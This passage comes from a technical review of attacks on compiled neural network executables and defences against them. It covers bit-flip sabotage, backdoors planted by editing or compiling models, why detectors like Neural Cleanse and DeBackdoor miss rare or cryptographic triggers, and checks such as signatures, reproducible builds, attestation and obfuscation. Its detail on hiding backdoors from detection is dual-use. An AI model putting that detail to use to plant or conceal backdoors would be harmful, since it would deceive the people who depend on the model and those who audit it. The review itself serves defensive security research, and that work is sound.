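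They studied 60 of these bits by hand to see why so little damage has such a large effect. Some flips changed the address where a layer stored its results, so parallel parts of the program overwrote one another's results. Others made a condition permanently false, so the program skipped a section of the calculation. A network passes every input through nearly all of its code, so such an error spoils almost every answer.

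The live attack covered only nine of the 16 executables. Chen and colleagues ran it five times on each, on a server with ordinary memory, and every run reduced accuracy to about 10%, the level of chance. One well-placed flip was enough, and the average of 1.4 flips reported in the abstract is the number of attempts. The first attempt succeeded in 71.1% of runs. Quantization gave little protection. Earlier attacks on weights needed 2 to 23 times as many flips for quantized models as for ordinary ones, but the quantized executables failed after 1.4 to 1.6 attempts on average.

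This is sabotage rather than a backdoor, because the programs stop working for everyone and their users would probably notice soon. Some flips come a little closer to a backdoor because they make the classifier favour one class whatever the input. A given class often had hundreds or thousands of such bits. But the effect is permanent and has no trigger, so the attacker can't choose when the error occurs. Early in the paper, Chen and colleagues say that their method extends easily to attacks on specific inputs. They are more careful in the results section, where they concede that fixing the output to one class may not count as a targeted attack in the usual sense.

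The attack also has little relevance to phones, because it assumes a shared server on which the attacker can run a program beside the victim's. The server's memory must be susceptible to Rowhammer. The fault is only in the running copy, so reloading the program from disk should remove it.

### What supports direct editing

Li and colleagues raise the remaining case in the NeuroDeX paper, where an attacker recovers a model from an executable and then plants a backdoor "by editing executables". They cite two works on backdoors, a paper on dynamic triggers and a general survey of backdoor learning, and neither title mentions compiled programs.

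BTD provides the nearest experimental support. When Liu and colleagues recompiled their recovered networks with the same compilers, the new image classifiers gave the same labels and practically the same confidence scores as the original programs. A small text model did the same on 50 random inputs. ResNet18 compiled by TVM first required the corrections already described. A third compiler, NNFusion, crashed when recompiling what they had recovered from two of its programs, so they could check those results only in PyTorch.

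Liu and colleagues noticed no change in the size or speed of the recompiled programs, although they give no figures. A user would have trouble telling such a program from the original by using it. BTD therefore makes it plausible that someone who can overwrite a victim's file could replace the whole program with a modified one. They did not modify any networks, however, and meant the recompiled ones to be exact copies. They mention patching and hardening as future uses of recovered models.

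The result also depends on near-perfect recovery. NeuroDeX's copies of quantized models agreed with the originals on only 72% of labels on average. A replacement built from such a copy would disagree with the original on more than a quarter of inputs even before anyone added a backdoor, which would be hard to overlook.

Editing a compiled program also differs from replacing it, because an attacker who kept the original file and changed only part of it would have to fit new weights into the compiler's rearranged and fused version of the network. Adding a new branch, as DeepPayload does, would also require new machine code. The bit-flip paper shows that changing the bits is trivial, since the researchers could do it in their own local copies by editing the files. But finding a change that preserves every normal answer and adds a hidden one is far harder than finding a random change that breaks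 the network.

A limited search of preprints found no published backdoor patched into a standalone executable. DeepPayload altered model files in phone apps, although Li and colleagues call it an attack on "compiled deep learning models" and Clifford and colleagues describe it as modifying a compiled binary. Clifford and colleagues also list *Subnet Replacement* (2021), an attack that adds a backdoor after deployment by changing a model's weights while it runs, without patching compiled code. The attack assumes some control over the operating system, and they give its average success rate as 96.1%.

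Childress and colleagues report that a commercial scanner has flagged suspicious branches in publicly shared models. The flagged models are also model files. According to the survey, no public analysis has shown that the branches can be triggered.

The lack of a published example is only weak evidence that direct editing is difficult, because few researchers seem to have tried it. It also means that no one has measured how often such a backdoor would work, how much it would reduce the model's accuracy, or how easily a defender would find it. The NeuroDeX paper's claim is plausible, but so far it is an inference from model recovery and from attacks on other kinds of files.

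## Why altered models pass inspection, and which checks catch them

Someone who receives a compiled model can look for misbehaviour or check that the model is the program its maker released. Most backdoor research tries to find misbehaviour, which is difficult and, for some constructions, provably infeasible. Comparing the file with a trusted original is much easier, but it requires having that original and can't show that the original was free of backdoors.

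### What backdoor detectors examine

Some detectors search the training data for poisoned images. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) notes that this doesn't help a client who has outsourced the training, because the client can't be sure which data the server used. Searching the data also wouldn't reveal a backdoor added after training. Other detectors need only the model and some correctly labelled examples. The best known is *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues.

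Their method treats a trigger as a shortcut. Making a clean classifier call every picture a stop sign normally takes large changes to each picture, but if a backdoor leads to that label, a small patch is enough. Neural Cleanse takes each label in turn and looks for the smallest patch that sends all pictures to it. The patched picture is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

where Δ holds the colours of the patch. The mask m sets how far they replace each original pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The method uses gradients to adjust m and Δ, making the label likely while keeping the sum of the mask small. It aims for a patch that works on more than 99% of the clean pictures.

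A label is suspicious if its patch is much smaller than the other labels' patches. Suppose a model has five labels whose smallest patches cover 12, 70, 74, 80 and 90 pixels. The median is 74, and the distances from it are 62, 4, 0, 6 and 16, which have a median of 6. Neural Cleanse multiplies this second median by 1.4826, a standard correction for normally distributed data, to get 8.9. The anomaly index of the 12-pixel label is 62 / 8.9, or about 7, which is above the threshold of 2.

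In tests, all six models with BadNets or TrojanNN backdoors had an index above 3, while the matching clean models had indexes below 2. The patch the method finds may differ from the attacker's. For one TrojanNN face recogniser, it found a patch equivalent to 311 pixels, in a different part of the picture, that worked about as well as the attacker's 3,481-pixel patch.

Neural Cleanse looks for small patches, so it can miss other kinds of triggers. *Checkerboard* (2026) tested a trigger that faintly changes the whole image. Neural Cleanse gave the two backdoored models indices of 0.96 and 1.12, so it flagged neither.

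### Running a detector on a compiled program

Neural Cleanse needs gradients, which a compiled program usually can't calculate. Estimating them by slightly changing one input number at a time would take about 150,000 runs for each colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, at every step of the search. The method is slow even with gradients. Searching a face recogniser with 1,283 labels took 5.2 hours on a graphics processor, and Wang and colleagues estimated that a full search of their largest models would take up to 17 days. Dropping unpromising labels early cut the 5.2-hour search to 1.3 hours.

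Some defences try to remove a backdoor without finding it, by retraining the model on clean data or deleting neurons that clean data doesn't activate. A compiled program has no training code, so a defender can't retrain it directly. Retraining may also fail if the backdoor is in the network's structure. Childress and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers reset all the weights and retrained the network on clean pictures. A BadNets backdoor then worked less than 2% of the time, but a structural one still worked 96.2% of the time.

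In *DeBackdoor*, Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025) consider a developer who receives a model as an executable, has a few clean samples and can only run it. Only two of the earlier detectors they compared worked under these conditions. Their own detector searches for a trigger by starting with a random one, making small changes and keeping those that move the model's output closer to the suspected label. Early in the search, it sometimes keeps a change that makes the trigger worse, to avoid getting stuck.

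A slightly better trigger rarely changes any label, so the detector needs a score that registers smaller improvements. For each picture, it subtracts the highest probability of any other label from the probability of the suspected one. It then averages

1 / (1 + e^(−λδ))

over the pictures, where δ is that difference and λ is a fixed number. With a large λ, each term is close to 1 if the picture gets the suspected label and close to 0 if it doesn't, so the average approximates the attack success rate.

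In tests of two attacks with subtle triggers, one that warps the image and one that adds faint noise, DeBackdoor's scores perfectly separated backdoored models from clean ones. But a developer with only one model has to choose a threshold in advance. Popovic and colleagues call 95% the standard threshold, yet their CIFAR-10 models with the faint-noise backdoor had an average score of 75% or less, so that threshold would miss at least a fifth of them.

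DeBackdoor also requires the user to specify roughly what kind of trigger to look for. Even when set to search for faint patterns, it missed the *Checkerboard* backdoor, and its best triggers for the attacker's label scored only 7% and 0.6%. A trigger that requires an exact match, such as ImpNet's, would probably be even harder to find, because an almost correct pattern has no effect and so gives the search no feedback that it is close.

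### Auditing the source model

Examining the source model before compilation avoids these difficulties because gradients are available, but it doesn't check the compiled file that will run. ImpNet adds its backdoor during compilation, so even a perfect detector would correctly pass the source model. Detectors that scanned DcL-BD's source models also found little.

Clifford and colleagues also considered a compiler test that changes a model in ways that shouldn't affect its answers, then checks that the compiled versions agree. This test finds ordinary compiler bugs but would miss ImpNet, because the compiled versions agree on every input without the trigger.

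### Why ordinary tests miss a rare trigger

If a fraction p of all test inputs contains the trigger, the probability that n independent tests all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For a trigger in one input out of a million, this gives:

| Number of tests | Probability that none contains the trigger |
| --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 99.0% |
| 100,000 | 90.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 36.8% |
| 3,000,000 | 5.0% |

Ten thousand correct answers do support the weaker conclusion that errors are rare on such inputs. If more than about 0.03% of them caused an error, the test would have had at least a 95% chance of finding one.

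The calculation assumes that the trigger turns up by chance, but the attacker chooses it and can pick something that never occurs in the test data. If no test picture shows a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note, p is zero and more pictures of the same kind won't help. Once the model is in use, the attacker can show it the trigger every time.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) give the example of a bank that buys a loan classifier from a dishonest supplier. The bank tests the classifier on past applications and finds it accurate. The supplier then sells applicants a small change to their applications that guarantees approval, such as altering the requested amount by a few units.

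### What the cryptographic proofs show

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable to anyone with realistic computing power. Their most general construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a private key can feasibly create but anyone with the matching public key can check. The altered classifier checks whether part of each input is a valid signature on the rest and, if it is, gives the attacker's answer.

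A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which this classifier differs from the original. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, although much of modern cryptography depends on this assumption. The construction works for any classifier, but it hides the backdoor only from people who query the model. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that anyone who inspects the network can easily find the signature check. That person still can't trigger the backdoor without the private key.

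Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result, in which the detector sees every weight and all the training data. It covers networks with one hidden layer, whose first weights are random numbers that training leaves unchanged. One type calculates

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

where training sets only the w. A dishonest trainer draws the g and b from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret direction. Adding the secret to an input reverses the sign of every cosine, and with it the answer. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve.

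A similar construction for ReLU networks assumes that sparse PCA is hard. Sparse PCA is the problem of finding a hidden direction, involving only a few coordinates, along which seemingly random data vary more than truly random data would.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended the stronger result to networks of any structure that have been scrambled with a method called indistinguishability obfuscation. This method makes two programs practically impossible to tell apart if they are the same size and give the same output for every input.

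A backdoored program gives different outputs from the honest one, so the proof needs another step. The program stores a number and runs the attacker's branch only if the input contains a short secret, called a seed, that a public generator turns into that number. With 128-bit seeds and 256-bit numbers, at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible numbers have a seed, so a truly random number almost certainly has none. If the program stores a random number, the branch almost certainly never runs, and the program behaves exactly like the honest one, so obfuscation hides the difference. Nobody can efficiently tell a generated number from a random one, so the version with a working backdoor is also hidden.

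This proof assumes one-way functions and secure indistinguishability obfuscation. The maker of an honest model must obfuscate it too, or the obfuscation alone would reveal which model is backdoored. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical". In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) say this kind of obfuscation is still far from practical.

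### Where the proofs stop

These theorems show that some backdoors can be undetectable, but editing an ordinary program doesn't automatically produce an undetectable backdoor. Neural Cleanse, for instance, found all six backdoors in its main tests. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) similarly proves that defence is impossible for function classes rich enough to support obfuscation, but some backdoors in those classes may still be poorly hidden.

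Newer work studies models closer to those used in practice. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) alter the last layers of trained image classifiers and cover the change with random noise. Neural Cleanse and two other detectors did little better than guessing, with an average advantage of 0.12 on a scale where 0 is guessing. The backdoor lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

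Their proof assumes that sparse PCA is hard and compares the backdoored model with a clean model that has received similar noise. Eggen and colleagues object that the noisy clean model is neither the original model nor a natural set of weights. This matters in practice because a defender who holds the original would see at once that the weights had changed. Eggen and colleagues' own backdoor doesn't need this noise, but they only conjecture that it is undetectable.

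Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger kind of undetectability, one that limits even detectors with unlimited computing power. Their result requires a fixed random first layer and restricts how strongly the later layers can stretch or shrink differences. Their backdoor lets its owner find pairs of different inputs with almost the same output, rather than choose a label. They add that the secret in the 2022 lattice construction gives its holder no real advantage, because someone without it can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples.

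*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if a backdoor enters a model only through the labels of poisoned training data, the rule that recognises its triggers can't be too hard to learn. Training must have learned that rule, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. The defender still has to obtain examples of triggered inputs, which may be difficult. The result also doesn't cover attackers who write weights or code directly.

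Neither set of results therefore covers an edited executable unless the attacker used one of the special constructions. The proofs also don't cover comparing the original and altered files. In the signature construction, a tester can query both models without ever finding a difference in their answers, but a file comparison would reveal a difference immediately.

### Hashes and signatures

SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256-bit fingerprints. Changing one byte of a 90-megabyte program gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same fingerprint. The defender can detect a change by comparing fingerprints, without understanding the change or knowing the trigger.

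The genuine hash must reach the defender by a route the attacker doesn't control, or the attacker could replace both the file and the hash. A digital signature solves most of this problem. The maker signs the hash with a private key, and the device checks the signature with a public key it already trusts.

When a model consists of several files, the maker can sign a list of their hashes. For a compiled model, the list should include the program, any separate weights file, the settings, and the class names. TVM and Glow can both store weights outside the program, so a signature on the program alone would not cover them. Models that an app downloads after installation need the same protection.

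A valid signature does not make a model safe. Clifford and colleagues stress that the user must still trust the signer's whole supply chain. If a developer unknowingly signs the output of an infected compiler, every later signature check will succeed.

### Rebuilding the program

A build is reproducible if the same source, compiler and settings always produce the same bytes. Someone else can then compile the source model again and compare hashes. This catches a file that an attacker changed after compilation. It also catches a compromised compiler if the second person uses a clean copy, but not if both people downloaded the same infected copy of TVM, because their hashes will match.

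Rebuilding can't expose a malicious source model, because an honest compiler turns a DcL-BD model into the same backdoored program every time. Some compilers also time several versions of an operator and keep the fastest. The fastest version can vary between runs, so the developer has to record the compiler's choices to make the build reproducible.

The compiler also needs an audit. According to Clifford and colleagues, automated tools would miss ImpNet's additions to a compiler's source code because the additions contain none of the usual programming errors. Reading the code line by line could reveal them, but few people do this for such large programs. Clifford's team advises users of safety-critical models to reject precompiled models and proprietary compilers that they can't verify.

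### Comparing answers and structures

A defender can run the source model and the compiled program on the same inputs and compare their outputs. This needs no labels, so millions of tests are feasible. At 10 milliseconds per run, three million inputs take a little over eight hours per model and have a 95% chance of including a trigger that occurs in one in a million inputs. That many tests would almost certainly miss ImpNet's image trigger, which has 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns.

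The comparison must allow for small differences in the scores, because compilation changes the rounding, and for larger ones if the compiler quantized the model. The comparison quickly reveals sabotage that reduces a classifier to guessing. A DcL-BD model would probably pass, because the original and compiled versions almost always agree on clean pictures.

A defender can also use a model decompiler to recover the operators, connections and weights from the program and compare them with the source model. They should match apart from rounding and known optimisations, so an extra branch could stand out however rare its trigger is. The recovered model also has gradients, so the defender can run Neural Cleanse on it.

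Nobody seems to have tested a model decompiler on a backdoored executable. One decompiler, BTD, once put about 73,000 weights in the wrong order, which an auditor could mistake for tampering. Decompilers also recognise only a limited set of operators, and the code that checks for a trigger may not resemble any of them. A decompiler that skipped this code would miss the backdoor, so an auditor should investigate every function in the executable that doesn't correspond to part of the source model.

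Comparing the structures by eye is unreliable. Childress and colleagues cite a study in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added part of a network. A program that lists every difference should do better.

DcL-BD's backdoor depends on rounding in the compiled program. Even a perfectly decompiled copy of the model may round differently in PyTorch and behave normally. The defender should therefore test the compiled program as well as the recovered copy.

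### Checking a running device

A device's owner who wants to deceive an app, such as one for parental control, may be able to disable the app's checks as well as alter its model. Remote attestation leaves the decision to a server. Protected hardware on the device records hashes of its software and signs them with a key that the owner can't read. The signed report includes a fresh random number from the server, so the owner can't reuse an old report. The server compares the hashes with the expected ones.

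Attestation can catch an altered model only if the report includes the model. A report on the operating system alone doesn't cover a file that an app loads later. Attestation also describes the device at one moment, so it misses a bit that flips in memory afterwards. Rehashing the running program's code at intervals would catch a lasting fault, because that code doesn't normally change, but the program could give wrong answers between checks.

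The table assumes that the defender has a genuine hash, source model or public key wherever the check needs one.

| Check | Replaced file | Compromised compiler | Malicious source model | Fault in memory | Device its owner controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detector on the source model | No | No | Sometimes | No | No |
| Hash or signature of the file | Yes | No | No | No | Not if the owner can disable the check |
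| Reproducible build | Yes | Yes, if the second compiler is clean | No | No | No |
| Comparing source and compiled answers | If ordinary answers change | Rarely, if the trigger is rare | Rarely | If it runs on the affected copy | Only with access to the device |
| Decompiling and comparing structures | Probably | Probably | No | Only from a copy of the memory | Only with access to the device |
| Attestation | Yes, if it covers the model | No | No | Only if repeated on the code in memory | Yes, if the hardware is secure |

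### Adversarial examples

No integrity check stops an adversarial example, because the program is still the genuine one.

Some defences work on the inputs instead, and might help against both attacks. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse one that averages a model's answers over noisy copies of the input. Inputs that differ only slightly then get nearly the same result, whether the difference is an adversarial pattern or a faint trigger. The defender only needs to run the model, so this also suits compiled programs. It only protects against changes up to a chosen size, which a Post-it note could easily exceed, and more noise makes the answers less accurate.

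Clifford and colleagues suggest running the program twice, once with slight noise, and treating very different answers as a warning. This doubles the computation, which they consider too much for many phone apps, and an attacker could design a trigger that still works with the noise.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents methods that provably remove or weaken backdoors without detecting them. These methods, too, require only running the model. The method that removes all backdoors at once assumes that the correct labels nearly follow a function with a particular mathematical structure, which is a strong assumption for photographs. Methods that need less computation protect only the answers to particular inputs.

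## Making compiled models harder to recover or alter, 2023 to 2026

Integrity checks detect a change after it has happened. Developers can also try to prevent people from reading or changing the model, mainly through obfuscation or protected hardware. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it produces the same outputs but is much harder to interpret. Protected hardware runs the model in a part of the device that the main operating system can neither read nor change. Obfuscation needs no special hardware, but the device's owner still has the whole model.

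Most of this work aims to prevent model theft. In the review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, half of the defence papers address theft, compared with about a quarter of the attack papers. The evidence therefore mostly shows whether an attacker can still recover a model, and seldom whether they can still fool or alter it.

### Hiding a model file

*ModelObfuscator* (Zhou, Grundy and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool for protecting TFLite files. It gives each layer a meaningless name and false dimensions, and adds connections and layers that do nothing. It also moves the weights out of the model file and into a modified copy of the TFLite runtime, which ignores the decoys and does the original calculation.

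The tests covered ten models and used three format converters, the file parser from the DeepPayload work, and an attack that searches for a similar public model. Without obfuscation, the converters and the parser each succeeded on nine or ten models, and the search succeeded on eight. With all the obfuscation techniques combined, every attempt failed. PGD and two other gradient attacks also failed, because the attack software could not get gradients from the obfuscated models.

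The obfuscated models gave exactly the same outputs as the originals on 1,000 random inputs. On a workstation, they took about 1% longer to run on average and used 20% more memory. The runtime needs extra code for every renamed layer, so the runtime and model together grew by 3 to 60 megabytes.

These tests show that existing automatic tools stop working, but not that the model is safe. The weights are now in a compiled library, and Zhou and colleagues did not try a model decompiler on it. They expect that analysing the library would take an attacker a lot of manual work, and they suggest also obfuscating it, but they tested neither idea. They also did not test the tool against an attacker who knew how it worked.

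### Obfuscating an executable

Software companies have long obfuscated ordinary programs, but the usual methods are poorly suited to compiled networks. In *Hardening Deep Neural Network Binaries against Reverse Engineering Attacks* (2025), Zhong, Wu and colleagues applied four general-purpose obfuscators to six networks. Three of the four completely defeated DnD, which analyses the code without running it. But an extended version of BTD, which analyses the program as it runs, still recovered 98.5% of the operators.

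General obfuscators add branches that never run, or scramble the order of the stored code. BTD can still record the real calculation in a single run and discard whatever does not contribute to the output. Some obfuscators also disguise arithmetic, but only on integers, and most of these networks use floating-point numbers.

The team, which included two of DnD's creators, then built NeuroShield, a modified version of TVM that obfuscates neural networks using three techniques. The first puts two or three complex operators, such as convolutions, into one function, where an ordinary compiler would put only one.

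The second technique adds fake operators. Suppose a value inside the network always lay between 1.5 and 2.5 on the training data. The obfuscated program runs the real next operator if the value is in that range, and a fake one otherwise. A genuine photograph should lead to the real operator, while the meaningless input that BTD uses will probably lead to a fake one. With two fakes for each of three operators, a function has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible paths.

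The third technique reorders the calculation so that no single output is finished early. BTD still works, but it has to record more instructions and takes about three times as long.

| Protection | Recovered by DnD, image models | Recovered by BTD, image models | Recovered by BTD, language models | Running time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| General, scrambled control flow | 0% | 100% | 100% | 1.8 to 7.1 times |
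| General, artificial instruction set | 0% | 100% | 94.8% | 194 to 633 times |
| NeuroShield | 0% | 3.0% | 47.2% | 1.08 to 1.36 times |

NeuroShield protects language models less well because their many side connections make it harder to combine operators. The highest running time in the last row is for ALBERT, a language model. Zhong and colleagues left out the reordering for ALBERT because reordering alone more than doubled its running time. The code of the six programs grew by 9% to 202%. The 202% increase was small relative to the whole program, which started with 239 kilobytes of code and 30 megabytes of weights. Memory use during calculation rose by 3% to 42%.

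The fake operators can also reduce accuracy, because the model runs the wrong calculation when a genuine input produces a number outside the expected range. Five of the six models lost less than half a percentage point on test data. The sixth, a protein model with only 4,674 training examples, fell from 89.3% to 86.0%. Zhong and colleagues recommend widening the ranges by about half, but do not report how this would affect recovery.

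They partly tested an attacker who knows about the fake operators. For four of the models, they gave a program-analysis tool five days to work out which inputs lead down which paths, and it fully resolved one of 34 functions. They did not test an attacker who has realistic inputs. They argue that attackers rarely know what valid inputs look like, because users often process their data before sending it to the model. This argument is more convincing for a server than for a phone app that accepts ordinary photographs.

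### Scrambling the arithmetic

NeuroShield hides where the calculations are but leaves the arithmetic itself unchanged. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Floating-Point Computation for Deep Neural Network Binaries with Mixed Boolean-Arithmetic Obfuscation*, disguise the arithmetic with a tool called FLOB. It relies on identities such as

x + y = (x ⊕ y) + 2 · (x ∧ y)

where ⊕ keeps the bits in which two integers differ and ∧ keeps the bits they share. In binary, 5 is 101 and 3 is 011. They differ in 110, which is 6, and share 001, which is 1, so the formula gives 6 + 2 = 8. A program can replace one addition with a long expression of this kind, which is hard to simplify again.

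The identity fails if a program applies it directly to floating-point numbers, because they store their size and digits in separate bits. FLOB therefore converts each number into an integer of about 2,240 bits, does the disguised calculation and converts the result back. It turns multiplication into a series of shifts and additions. The protected models gave exactly the same outputs as the originals in all the tests.

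BTD recovered 4.51% of the functions. Hu and colleagues report that this is 32.82 percentage points lower than with NeuroShield, which implies 37.3% for NeuroShield. They took that rate from the NeuroShield paper instead of repeating the test, and it is hard to reproduce from that paper's results, which average 25% if image and language models count equally and 44% if every function counts equally. FLOB probably does have an advantage over NeuroShield, but its size is unclear.

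Fully protected models ran 10 to 133 times slower, and about 62 times slower on average. MobileNetV2 normally takes 23 milliseconds per image on the test machine, but with its reported slowdown it would take more than two seconds. Protecting only a tenth of the floating-point operations still made the models about 40 times slower on average. Hu and colleagues call this performance practical, which seems optimistic for any system that has to respond to camera images.

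FLOB's developers also ran three tools that simplify disguised arithmetic on 200 expressions from the models. At FLOB's lightest setting, the tools solved 64.7%, 57.1% and 36.2% of the expressions, and stronger settings lowered these rates. The tools were made for integer expressions and nobody adapted them to FLOB, so the test did not cover an attacker who had prepared for it. Neither FLOB's developers nor NeuroShield's tried a decompiler that uses a language model, such as NeuroDeX.

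### Running the model in protected hardware

A trusted execution environment is a part of a device that stays isolated even if an attacker controls the main operating system. Many phones have one based on Arm's TrustZone, which divides the processor into a normal and a secure side. *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) explains that few apps use the secure side for neural networks because it typically has only 10 to 32 megabytes of memory and no access to the accelerator that makes networks fast.

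Earlier designs worked around this by running part of the network on the normal side. Some left that part unprotected, while others disguised its weights, which takes extra time and may not be safe. *Game of Arrows* (2025) found a weakness common to the existing lightweight disguises for large language models.

ASGARD puts the whole network in a separate virtual machine. A hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines, keeps Android out and gives the virtual machine direct use of the accelerator, whose usual software works without changes.

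On a commercial Android chip, ASGARD ran MobileNetV1 4.33 times faster than an earlier design with disguised weights, according to the slides by Moon and colleagues. Its main source of overhead is interruptions. When the accelerator does not support an operator, it returns the work to the processor, and the resulting signal has to pass through Android. Moon and colleagues regrouped the operators to reduce these interruptions. In their best result, exits from the virtual machine fell from 13 to 2 for one object detector, and the protected version ran 1.36% faster than the unprotected one because of the regrouping, not the isolation. In two small language networks, exits fell only from 26 to 16 and from 38 to 20.

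Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) proposed a TrustZone design for language models on phones. In this design, the normal and secure sides take turns using the accelerator.

ASGARD's protection depends on the hypervisor and on the software on TrustZone's secure side, which can read everything, but not on Android. It should therefore stop a device owner who has taken control of Android. Moon and colleagues exclude attackers who physically tamper with the accelerator or its connections, such as an owner with laboratory equipment. This is an awkward limit because their slides describe malicious device owners as the attackers, and an owner can open the device. The evidence for ASGARD's security is mainly an analysis of the design.

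### Moving the vulnerable bits

Obfuscation can also protect a running program from bit flips. An attacker who uses Rowhammer has to know where in memory a vulnerable bit is. *ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) inserts random numbers of instructions that do nothing, to shift the code after them. It protects weights similarly, by adding neurons and layers that do not affect the result.

Flipping the bits that Yan and colleagues had identified as vulnerable lowered the accuracy of three image classifiers compiled with TVM to between 17% and 21% on average. When ObfusBFA protected the classifiers, the same flips had no effect. The protection changed running time by between −0.6% and +4.5% and increased file size by up to 11%.

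But Yan and colleagues looked for vulnerable bits only in conditional jumps, the instructions that choose between two paths. They found 72 to 112 in each program, whereas the original bit-flip study of compiled networks found 16,599 on average. Their defence, ObfusBFA, also assumes that random flips are nearly harmless because fewer than 0.01% of bits are vulnerable. The earlier study found that about 2% of code bits were vulnerable, and at that rate one random flip in 50 would still reduce the classifier to guessing. ObfusBFA therefore probably protects executables less well than its results suggest.

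The tests on weights include an existing backdoor attack called TBT, which calculates a trigger and then flips about 100 to 150 bits in a model's last layer so that the model responds to the trigger. On five unprotected models, which ran in PyTorch and not as executables, the attack success rate was 77% to 100%. With ObfusBFA, it was at most 8.1%.

Of these defences, ObfusBFA was tested most directly against an informed attacker, who knows the method but not the random layout and so also flips many neighbouring bits. The compiled programs crashed more often but did not lose accuracy. For flips in the weights, the paper reports no significant drop in accuracy, although one model fell from 84.4% to about 76%.

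An attacker who could read the new layout could find the vulnerable bits again. Yan and colleagues therefore suggest regularly producing a new version of the program, for example every ten minutes. This is feasible on a server, but each version has a different hash, so the system that produces the versions would also have to sign them.

### What a hidden model still allows

Hiding the weights keeps an attacker from computing exact gradients, but the attacker can still query the model. In the DnD experiment, the black-box attack was weaker than the one that used the recovered model, but it still caused many errors. Hiding the weights completely would not have prevented it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that ModelObfuscator does not stop query-based attacks.

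Someone can also train an imitation on the model's answers. Zhong and colleagues expect this to still be possible with NeuroShield, but to take more computing power. In *AegisGuard* (2025), which studies models in protected hardware, imitations were about 39% accurate even when the hardware shielded the entire model.

Neither NeuroShield's developers nor FLOB's attacked the partial copies that BTD still recovered, so it is unknown how much those copies would help make adversarial examples. NeuroScope's results suggest that knowing only a model's structure helps a little.

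Secrecy is even less effective against alteration, because DeepPayload, ImpNet and the bit-flip attack on executables all worked without knowledge of the victim's weights. An attacker who can replace the whole file does not need to understand the old one. Protected hardware can stop other software from changing a model while it runs, but it also protects any backdoor already in the model.

Obfuscation can make an altered model harder to detect. NeuroShield's fake operators and a backdoor's hidden branch would both run only under conditions that ordinary inputs should never meet. An auditor who decompiled the obfuscated program would have trouble telling the two apart, and would probably recover too little of the program to compare it with the source model. Developers who obfuscate a model should therefore audit it first and sign the obfuscated version, so that users can check it without reading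 its code.
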